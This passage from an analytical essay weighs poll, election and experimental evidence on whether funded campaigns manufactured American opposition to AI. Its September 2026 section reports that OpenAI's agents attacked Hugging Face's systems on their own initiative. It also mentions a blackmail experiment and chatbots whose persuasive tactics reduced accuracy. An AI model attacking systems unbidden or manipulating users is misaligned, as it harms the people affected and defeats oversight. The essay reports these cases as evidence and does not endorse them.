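Comparisons between countries are easier to find. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and reports that roughly half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI. The median across all 25 countries was 34 percent. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives the lowest figures from the same survey, 19 percent in India and 16 percent in South Korea. The best-documented safety campaigns are American or British and in English, so they are unlikely to explain the high levels of concern in Italy and Greece.

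Wealth explains some of the pattern. Pew repeated its survey in 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. People there are also more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries, according to *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026). Office workers, whose tasks chatbots do best, make up more of the workforce in rich countries. But income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is also rich and was the least concerned country in the 2025 survey.

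The United States also ranks near the top for concern about AI in a separate survey. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm unconnected to the American political network of that name. Asked whether AI would make society better or worse, Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, then the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Brazil is therefore among the most worried countries in one survey and the most hopeful in the other. Opinion there may have changed, but people can also worry about AI in daily life and still expect it to be good for the country, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

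An objector can fairly point out that the United States has the most safety money and some of the most negative opinion. But it also has the biggest AI companies, a huge data-centre construction programme and a long series of layoffs that employers have blamed on AI, and a ranking of countries can't separate these causes. Britain is slightly more informative, because ControlAI is based there, yet the British were less negative than the French. Canadians were as negative as Americans, but they watch a lot of American media, so they don't count as an independent case.

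Differences within countries also fit poorly with the claim that campaigns produced the opposition. In the 25-country survey, people who used the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, while heavy users were more likely to be enthusiastic. If sponsored videos had caused most of the fear, heavy users should have been the most afraid. Age and education explain part of this difference, and the survey preceded most of the sponsorship, so the pattern mainly counts against the claim that advocates had already manufactured the opposition by 2025.

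### The content of the fears

Marketers at the Seismic Foundation wanted to know which warnings would make people act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They showed them to 1,063 Americans, who each answered 15 questions. For each question, people chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

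Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was second-worst for some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Seismic's message test made people choose the most compelling reason to sign a petition, and a risk they didn't choose may still frighten them. The test therefore doesn't support The Philadelphia Inquirer's summary of the research, which said that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in several polls from 2023 to 2025, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57 percent were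 concerned about jobs and 60 percent about relationships. When people were asked about each concern separately, about as many were worried about loss of control as about jobs.

The 60 percent also stayed roughly constant while the movement kept warning about that danger. Seismic has a motive for stressing this, because it wants donors to pay for a different kind of campaign. But people on the safety side are still admitting that three years of prominent warnings hadn't produced a mass movement.

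Other surveys from before the 2026 campaigns also found that the public had its own worries. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, Americans rated 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a post about a series of small surveys, estimates in its title how many Americans had heard the extinction argument. It reports that some people who hadn't heard it supported strong measures too, such as a government pause. The argument can't have persuaded people who had never heard it, although the same campaigners might have reached them with a different one.

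People's stated fears stop being useful evidence in 2026, because the advocates changed the topics they campaigned on. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended talking about jobs and children, and the Protect What's Human campaign featured working people and a bereaved mother. Someone who told a pollster in June 2026 that AI would take their job might have been repeating FLI's message, news about layoffs, or AI executives' own predictions of large job losses, and the answer would be the same in each case.

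### September 2026

By September the news was already bad for the AI industry. The newsletter Obsolete, which is critical of AI companies, traces the run of alarming stories to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked, on their own initiative, the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, put the thread at 169 million views five days later.

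Statements from inside the industry over the next few days probably had as much effect as the thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds above 10 percent within a decade. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, warned that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better safeguards, and that most people could then die. Dario Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", then published his call for the leading companies to slow down together.

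Senior people at the accused companies largely confirmed the accusation, whereas an aeroplane maker would normally deny that its planes were likely to crash. Readers didn't need to trust any charity to find that confirmation alarming.

#### Did opinion jump?

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll from that month of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 percent were almost certain it could, and 22 percent thought the risk very small or nonexistent. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development.

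A single poll can't show a change, and asking whether AI "could destroy humanity" is different from asking about losing control of it, which 60 percent had said concerned them in earlier years. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) supports an increase in concern, but Pew's last poll was in June, so it can't confirm one. Far more people were certainly discussing extinction in September than in August, but it is less clear how many of them changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

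Worry also differed by party. In the YouGov poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. Travis M. had found no significant effect of political alignment in the earlier study. Trump officials' attacks on the safety movement that month may have created a gap, but the evidence for this is weak because the three surveys asked different questions.

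#### The charge that somebody staged it

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. In Politico's poll, 26 percent thought AI leaders were issuing such warnings as a marketing stunt.

The details don't fit a stunt. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he left two months before his stock options would have vested. And a company about to sell shares has little to gain when one of its senior scientists writes that it doesn't know how to control its future product. Anthropic may still have benefited from the crisis without having arranged it, since Amodei's essay let him appear as the responsible executive. paddo complains that Amodei agreed with the whistleblower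 and then set out a plan to keep building.

Other critics suspected the safety movement. Obsolete answers that no astroturf campaign can collect 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would have a better reputation by now. This is a fair point about scale, but it doesn't rule out a paid campaign that ordinary users then spread. X also counts a view every time it displays a post, including to the same person twice or to someone reading it to mock it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported the count as "100 million people", which the count can't support.

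Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 is a more useful comparison. Leike was much more senior than Coxon and publicly complained about safety when he left. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which implies about six million for Leike. Donors were already funding safety groups heavily in 2024, and those groups had every reason to promote Leike's resignation, but they couldn't make it a national event. Later events, including the attack on Hugging Face, and Coxon's blunter language are likelier explanations for the difference than funding.

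#### Whose alarm was it?

Advocates spread the stories that made September alarming, but they didn't have to invent them, because most of the events came from the industry itself. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, an Anthropic researcher wrote the thread, and executives and senior scientists at both companies added warnings.

The movement's donors helped to supply AI companies with staff and to finance Anthropic, so the objector can fairly reply that a warning from Anthropic's staff isn't wholly independent of the safety movement. Some of the staff probably learned to think about extinction from people whom the donors supported. That would explain why they interpret what they see as dangerous, but it doesn't account for the events themselves, since the donors' grants didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack anyone.

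Some of the most extreme alarm about AI online may have come from the industry's own campaigners. Obsolete recounts an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston, who connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posed as a fanatical opponent of AI, claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and posted a picture of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, somebody on the industry's side was manufacturing fear of AI to discredit the people who feel it. Obsolete gives no audience figures for the account, so there is no reason to think it changed many minds about AI.

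### The 2026 elections

Elections are a more direct test of the power of money than polls are, because the spending has a date, a place and a result. But people choose candidates for many reasons besides AI.

Stan reports that Alex Bores finished second in June's Democratic primary in New York, although his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future, the industry's network, by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result removed an opponent of the network but was not a victory for lighter regulation.

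A large spending advantage wasn't enough for the safety side to win this race, even among Democrats in a city where the cause was popular enough for two leading candidates to adopt it. But one race can't show whether the money worked. Bores might have done worse without Public First's money, or won if nobody had spent anything against him.

The industry suffered a clearer defeat in November. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that ties to the AI industry had become grounds for attacking a candidate, and that the industry's support may have made the attack easier.

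Graham's defeat was also part of a bad night for her party. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, so the same national swing hurt candidates backed by AI money from both sides. Leading the Future's results elsewhere are even weaker evidence of influence, since the network mostly chose safe seats, where its candidates were likely to win anyway. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

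Sledge thinks the committees were cautious because they had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise the data-centre boom. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. According to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. They had reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as electricity bills.

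These results are evidence that companies can't simply buy public support, at least with tens of millions of dollars in a year when the public was hostile to AI. By the same reasoning, they also weaken the claim that safety groups bought that hostility with similar sums. But reversing a popular opinion is harder than encouraging it, so the industry's failure doesn't prove that the advocates' spending had no effect.

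### Effects that trends could miss

Concern could have stayed flat in Pew's surveys because two effects canceled out. Suppose that growing used to chatbots would have lowered concern from 52 to 45 percent between 2023 and 2026, but advocates' campaigns added the seven points back. Pew's figures would be the same. The two effects would have had to stay closely matched for three years, which would be a coincidence, though a possible one. By the same reasoning, an industry critic could claim that company marketing prevented a rise in concern.

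Slow effects are a more serious gap, because the donors funded experts for years before they paid for messages to the public. Trippenbach and colleagues cite election research from the 1940s which found that voters took many of their opinions from people they trusted in their communities, who followed the news. Funding experts could influence the public in the same way, if a grant supports a think tank, the think tank's work shapes newspaper coverage, and well-informed readers pass on what they read to their neighbours. On this account, the donors had prepared journalists to see AI as dangerous before 2023, and ChatGPT only gave them a reason to write about it. A graph that starts in 2021 has no data from before that preparation began.

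The donors' experts talked mainly about catastrophe, while the public worried about work, scams and relationships. This difference counts against the strong version of the account, in which the public got its fears from the experts. The experts could still have made journalists more suspicious of AI in general, and the public could then have found its own reasons to oppose it.

Researchers could look for that weaker effect in newspaper articles about AI from early 2023. They could identify which of the quoted experts had received grants from the movement's donors, then compare the tone of articles that quoted them with the tone of the rest. Italy would be a good place to repeat the comparison. If Italian newspapers had seldom quoted such experts, and Italians became as worried as Americans anyway, the donors' long investment in elite opinion would be a poor explanation for public concern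 in either country.

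## Experiments on how far messages about AI move opinion

Anyone who could have read the extinction warnings of 2023 could also have tried ChatGPT, so opinion trends can't separate the effects of the two. An experiment can, because the researcher chooses at random who sees a message. Suppose 2,000 people take a survey, and a random half of them first see a warning about AI. On average, the two halves will be alike in age, politics, job worries and everything else, including traits nobody measured, and both will be exposed to the same news. If 60 percent of those who saw the warning then want stricter rules, compared with 55 percent of the others, the estimated persuasion effect is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

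A change in opinion is hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of existential risk among 89 people rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. All of them had chosen to attend, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. In a pilot that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned. This is even weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how much they have changed. The Seismic Foundation's message test also had no comparison group, so Trippenbach and colleagues can rank the messages but can't say whether any of them changed people's minds.

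### Warnings

The largest experiments on extinction warnings are reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The three experiments, from the first half of 2024, had 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to read like the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

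The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 7 and 6 percent of the scale's range. When the third experiment asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the effect was about 3 percent of the range and no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

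The experiments also tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, reading the existential headlines appeared to lower people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. The third and largest experiment found no such effect. In all its groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than existential ones.

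This is a problem for the factual claim in the symmetry objection, because the headlines moved opinion mainly on extinction, while most of the public's worries are about other things. In the first experiment, the headlines also slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points, but in the third the rise was only 0.12 points and was not statistically significant after the same correction.

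Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer reading than five headlines. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they gave people seven or eight pages, with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. Among the 97 Americans who read this packet and passed a comprehension test, the average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 4. Confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, and views on whether AI would replace workers didn't change.

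Compared with reading neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, reading three alarming articles probably made people more worried about humans losing control of AI. Agreement that this might happen fell slightly after the alarming articles, from 3.21 to 3.07, but it fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 after the neutral ones. The survey asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later ones were apparently harder to agree with. Hou and colleagues report only the before-and-after change for the alarming articles, because they included those articles to check that their survey could detect a change at all.

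The experiment also got much more attention from each person than a campaign can. Participants earned $16.50 for the whole task, which took them 38 minutes on average. If the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had spent $8 million at that rate, it would have reached about 485,000 people.

### Messages for and against

A fair test of symmetry needs messages from both sides in the same experiment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran one with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy and others read one about how much energy it uses. Each text came from either a scientist or a journalist. The subject is far from superintelligence, but the experiment allows a comparison between favorable and unfavorable messages about AI, which the tests of warnings don't.

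Both texts changed support for regulation by only about a fifth as much as they changed the belief they addressed. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points and the positive text raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5 points after the negative text and fell by 4 after the positive one, though the fall could have been chance. The positive text had much more effect on support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling, which rose by 15 points, about three quarters of the text's effect on the belief. This may be because the subsidy was for the kind of technology the text had praised.

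The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no clear effect on that view. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the positive text was about energy-saving technology for buildings and the negative text was about AI as a whole. An industry campaigner could instead conclude that fear is easier to produce than enthusiasm. The positive text did make people more willing to buy an AI-enabled thermostat or pay for a chatbot subscription, and the negative text had no clear effect on either.

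Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist hardly mattered. Another experiment, with more than 1,500 Americans, likewise found that a message labelled as AI-generated persuaded people just as much as one labelled as an expert's. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that those messages moved views by almost 10 points on policies such as paying student athletes. Most people have no firm views on that subject, so they were easier to persuade.

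The table converts the results to a percentage of the full length of each scale, so that they are roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Five extinction headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1 to 5) | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Five extinction headlines | The same | +0.31 (1 to 10) | 3%, may be chance |
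| Hou and colleagues | Seven or eight pages of warnings | AI's impact on society | −0.40 (0 to 4) | 10%, before and after |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's energy use | AI's environmental impact | −29.4 (−100 to 100) | 15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's energy use | Support for regulation | +5.4 (−100 to 100) | 3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's energy savings | AI's environmental impact | +20.5 (−100 to 100) | 10% |
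| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's energy savings | Support for regulation | −4.2 (−100 to 100) | 2%, may be chance |

### Real advertisements, rivals and fading

Real campaign advertisements tend to move opinion less than texts written for an experiment. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 people and 49 advertisements. On average, one viewing moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 of a percentage point, though the effect on voting intentions could have been due to chance. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones. Advertisements about AI could be more effective, because most voters know much less about superintelligence than they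 already knew about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

Testing can also help a campaign pick its better advertisements. Hewitt et al. (2024) analysed an archive of experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements with the testing company Swayable. Some advertisements worked noticeably better than others, and it was hard to predict which ones without testing. This favours whoever can afford both the tests and the airtime. Messages about AI are already being tested. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods supplement framing the social implications of AI* describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 American adults, all meant to find better ways for advocates to talk about AI.

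Most of these experiments show people only one side of a debate in which the public hears both. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, gave people competing arguments about limits on urban growth and about a hate group's right to hold a rally. When both sides had strong arguments, people ended up near the views they would have held anyway. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often. This supports Habermas's view that rivalry is a safeguard, although "strong" here meant that people found an argument persuasive, which can be true of a false argument.

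Whether opposing messages cancel out also depends on timing. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard the two sides weeks apart, most leaned towards the side they had heard last, because the earlier message's effect had faded. In a buy-in test with a fixed date, the side with more money left for the final week would have an advantage.

The best-known measurement of how quickly persuasion fades comes from Texas. In 2006, Governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists randomize when its television ads started in different parts of the state and how many ran. *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) found that the heaviest week of advertising raised Perry's support by almost five points, but most of that gain had disappeared about a week later.

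### Chatbots

A conversation can persuade more than an advertisement, because a chatbot can answer a person's particular objection. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had almost 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards the position the model argued for. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

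A message can be both persuasive and accurate. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and let the model offer only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, and they could detect no loss of effect. Opinion that changes this way isn't manufactured, because people received evidence they could weigh. But whoever runs the chatbot still selects the evidence, and a model could say only accurate things while leaving out most of the case against its owner.

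AI companies, not safety advocates, control chatbots. FLI has to pay for every ad view, whereas millions of people open a chatbot on their own. None of these experiments shows that a company has tuned its chatbot to defend the industry. Outsiders could look for such a bias by asking the model the same questions repeatedly. The effect of a biased chatbot would depend on how many people discussed AI regulation with it. If 5 percent of adults did so before a vote, and each moved 9 points, national opinion would shift by about half a point. If half of adults did, it would shift by 4.5 points.

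### What $8 million and $100 million could buy

How far advertising can move a poll depends on the price per view, the share of adults who take in the message, the immediate effect on those people, and how much of that effect remains at the time of the poll.

**Price.** According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, the industry group Build American AI paid between $500,000 and $600,000 for 10 to 12 million views of the advertisements it used to sign up supporters, or 5 cents a view. At that price, the $8 million that FLI said it could spend in its first five states would buy 160 million views, if none of it went on production or staff. That would be nearly seven views for each of the about 24 million adults in those states.

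**Reach.** Online platforms may count a few seconds of watching as a view, and people talk during television advertisements. The ceiling case still assumes that 80 percent of adults take in the message, and the moderate case assumes that half do.

The ceiling for the effect of messages is 10 points, slightly more than in the experiment Hedrih describes, where people without firm views received a message that argued directly for the policy. The moderate case uses 2 points, nearly three times the average that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for voting intentions, because opinions about AI are newer. Treating a 10-point move on an attitude scale as 10 in every 100 people changing sides is a rough conversion, accurate only if opinions are spread evenly along the scale.

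Both cases assume that 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, as it did in the chatbot conversations. That is generous for advertising, because the effect of the ads in Texas faded faster.

In the ceiling case, opinion in the five states would shift by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points by the end of the campaign, and 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 points of that shift would remain a month later. The five states have about 9 percent of the country's adults, so national opinion would shift by 0.7 points by the end of the campaign, and 0.3 points would remain a month later. In the moderate case, opinion in the five states would shift by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point.

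A $100 million campaign across the whole country would buy 2 billion views for about 270 million adults.

| | $8 million in five states | $100 million nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Views per adult | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| **Ceiling case** | | |
| Shift where the advertisements run | 8 points | 8 points |
| National shift at the end | 0.7 | 8 |
| National shift a month later | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| **Moderate case** | | |
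| Shift where the advertisements run | 1 point | 1 point |
| National shift at the end | 0.1 | 1 |
| National shift a month later | Under 0.1 | 0.4 |

The two campaigns have almost the same effect on the people they reach, because the extra $92 million pays for reaching more states rather than reaching anyone more often.

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A campaign could have created that majority only if it added at least 14 of the 64 points. FLI's $8 million campaign accounts for less than one point, even in the ceiling case and even if it had ended the day before the poll. A $100 million campaign accounts for at most 8 points, so 56 percent would still have said "too fast" without it. In the moderate case, 63 percent would have said so.

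Keeping opinion at that level would also be expensive. If 60 percent of an 8-point shift disappears every month, the campaign has to replace 4.8 points a month, which costs $60 million at the same rate, or $720 million a year. That annual cost is about nine times what all the AI committees spent on the 2026 congressional elections.

The objector's sums would work if the 3.2 points left after a month never faded and each new campaign added another 3.2. Five campaigns at $100 million each would then add 16 points, enough to create the majority. Every ceiling assumption would have to hold at once, and each campaign would have to find as many persuadable people as the one before. The advertising would also cost $500 million, as much as Weiss-Blatt's first total for everything the safety movement did.

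The same limits apply to the industry. A $100 million campaign for AI, about what Leading the Future announced at its launch, would cut the 64 percent to no lower than 56 and probably to about 63. Neither side can buy a large majority at these prices, but either could tip a close vote. In FLI's poll, outright and conditional supporters of superhuman AI together made up 50 percent, and in a buy-in test that close, a one-point shift would decide the result. The wording of the question could still matter far more, since the 42-point swing in the AI Policy Institute's poll is more than five times the largest shift $100 million could produce.

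### What the experiments miss

Some of the gaps make these effects look too big. Participants have agreed to read or watch the messages, they often answer a minute later, and many are paid survey-takers from online panels. Other gaps make the effects look too small, and the objector's case is stronger there.

Nearly all the experiments on AI test a single exposure, while a person may encounter the same idea every week for years. Hou and colleagues warn that effects too small for them to detect could still matter if they build up or reach very large populations. Chong and Druckman found that an argument's strength mattered more than its repetition, but their participants heard the repeated arguments in a single sitting.

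People in the control groups also see news about AI outside the experiment. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares news stories about AI from around the world and finds that North American coverage puts more emphasis on caution, largely because it is more negative. Americans in a control group may therefore have seen dozens of warnings that month. The experiment then measures the effect of one more warning, and the first few may have had a much larger effect. If donors influenced that coverage through the experts and reporters they funded, no experiment with headlines would detect it, because both groups would already have been exposed to the coverage.

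People also take cues from politicians they trust. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated, in line with what their parties' leaders were saying. These voters may have followed their leaders, or they may have chosen a party that already agreed with them. If they followed their leaders, a donor could move more opinion by persuading one senator than by buying a million views.

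Messages can also set the agenda, which means influencing what people think about rather than what they think. A campaign could leave everyone's opinion of AI unchanged and still turn it from a subject they never mention into one that decides their vote. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to do this, and cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and *Blackfish*, a documentary about captive orcas, as films that did it for other causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against extinction warnings distracting individuals, but leave open whether the warnings redirect funding and regulators' attention.

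Agenda-setting can also work against whoever pays for it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observes that the industry's political spending made AI more visible to voters as an issue. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was far from leading a crowded primary. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had helped his campaign. Some of the opposition to AI may therefore be a side effect of the industry's spending to reduce it.

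A campaign could measure part of what these experiments miss by copying the Texas design. FLI or Build American AI could choose at random which television markets see its advertisements first, and an independent pollster could interview people in all of them for several months. The difference in opinion between markets would then include the effects of local news stories and arguments between neighbours that the advertisements set off. It would still leave out the effects of anything that spread nationally, such as a resignation thread with 169 million views.

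## A standard that treats both sides alike

Even a perfect experiment would show only how far a campaign moved opinion, not whether the resulting opinion should count. Deciding that requires a standard, and each camp tends to propose one that disqualifies its opponents. To guard against this, people judging the question should use only criteria they would still accept if the two sides changed places.

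### The swap rule

If a critic of the safety movement says officials should ignore any opinion that billionaires paid to shape, the critic would also have to ignore support for AI that Marc Andreessen's and Ben Horowitz's money produced. A safety advocate might want to exclude campaigns whose backers would profit from the result, but that rule could exclude Public First Action, whose largest known donor is Anthropic. An industry group might object to appeals to fear, but its own warning that regulation would mean losing the technology race is also an appeal to fear.

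The swap rule can reject some criteria, but it can't supply good ones, and bad ones can pass it. Someone could sincerely agree to ignore every opinion that wealthy donors had tried to shape, but that would leave almost no opinions to count. Deciding by coin toss would pass too. A criterion also needs a reason, and the definition of manufactured opinion provides three: concealment, deception and sheer spending. Rules for campaigners can deal with concealment and deception. Whoever measures opinion has to offset spending by making sure that people hear both sides.

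People are bad at guessing what they would accept if they were in their opponents' position. Officials could check whether assessors treat both sides alike by giving two separate panels the same description of a campaign, one with the real sponsor's name and the other with an opponent's. If the verdicts differed, the assessors would be judging the sponsor rather than the conduct.

A standard can treat both sides alike and still set different thresholds for different decisions. Someone can demand a larger majority for building superintelligence than for keeping a ban, as long as they base this on the harm a mistake could do and would demand the same majority for any step that was as dangerous and as hard to reverse.

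### Seven conditions

Three conditions apply to campaigners:

- Disclosure: the message itself names the organisation that paid, along with anyone who supplied most of that organisation's money. A list of grants on a website isn't enough.
- Accuracy: the campaigner can give a source for every factual claim and presents forecasts as forecasts.
- No false grassroots: nobody passes off paid or recruited support as spontaneous.

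Four apply to the measurement:

- Independence: nobody who campaigns on either side pays for the measurement or runs it.
- Published wording: the organisers release every question, briefing and result, in the order people saw them.
- Both sides' best arguments: each side writes or approves its own case, and everyone whose answer counts hears both.
- Stability: at least two rounds, some months apart, put the result on the same side of the threshold.

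Requiring campaigners to name their main donors would affect both camps, since neither Build American AI nor Public First Action has to disclose its donors.

A breach by a campaigner shouldn't void the measurement. If a single dishonest advertisement could cancel a buy-in test, the side that expected to lose would have a reason to run such an advertisement. Officials should penalise the campaigner, publish a correction and let the test go ahead. But if the measurement doesn't meet one of its own conditions, its result shouldn't count, however well the campaigners behaved.

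### The Maryland survey

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) at the University of Maryland has come close to meeting the four measurement conditions. From 30 July to 7 August 2025, it surveyed 1,202 American adults about six proposals for regulating AI. PPC briefed respondents, showed them arguments for and against most of the proposals, and asked how convincing each argument was before asking for a decision. Most pollsters ask for an opinion straight away. The survey took about 20 minutes.

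According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material to check that the briefings were accurate and balanced and that the arguments were the best available. The program's full questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has footnotes showing where many of the arguments came from. One source for the case against regulation is a submission by the Center for Data Innovation on the website of ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose's polling. The survey therefore presented the views of regulation's opponents partly in their own terms.

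One proposal would make companies pass a test before using AI for decisions about loans, jobs, medical cover and similar matters. Respondents read that government has a duty to prevent mass harm and already tests new drugs, and 83 percent found this convincing. They then read that AI programs are nothing like drugs and that so much caution would hurt innovation, and 60 percent found that convincing too. At least 43 percent therefore found both arguments convincing, which suggests many people were weighing them rather than just backing a side. After four more pairs of arguments, 79 percent favoured the proposal.

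The table shows the share of respondents who found each argument convincing, given as a range where there were several figures, and final support in each of three years. The 2024 figures come from the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). *Common Ground 2026* covers a national survey of 2,509 adults.

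| Proposal | Arguments for | Arguments against | Support 2024 | Support 2025 | Support 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use for high-impact AI | 77–84% | 59–69% | 81% | **79%** | 78% |
| Government audits of AI already in use | None shown | None shown | 77% | **78%** | 74% |
| Disclosure of training data to government | 78–80% | 59–66% | 72% | **74%** | Not reported |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83–84% | 53–57% | 83% | **80%** | 86% |
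| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 53–56% | 84% | **80%** | 82% |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 81% | **74%** | 79% |

PPC also asked people to rate how acceptable each proposal was from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". For the proposal for tests before use, 70 percent chose a number above 5 and another 15 percent chose 5. A buy-in test could use the same scale, because consenting to something often means tolerating it rather than wanting it. The designers would have to decide beforehand which answers counted as buy-in.

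#### Where the survey falls short

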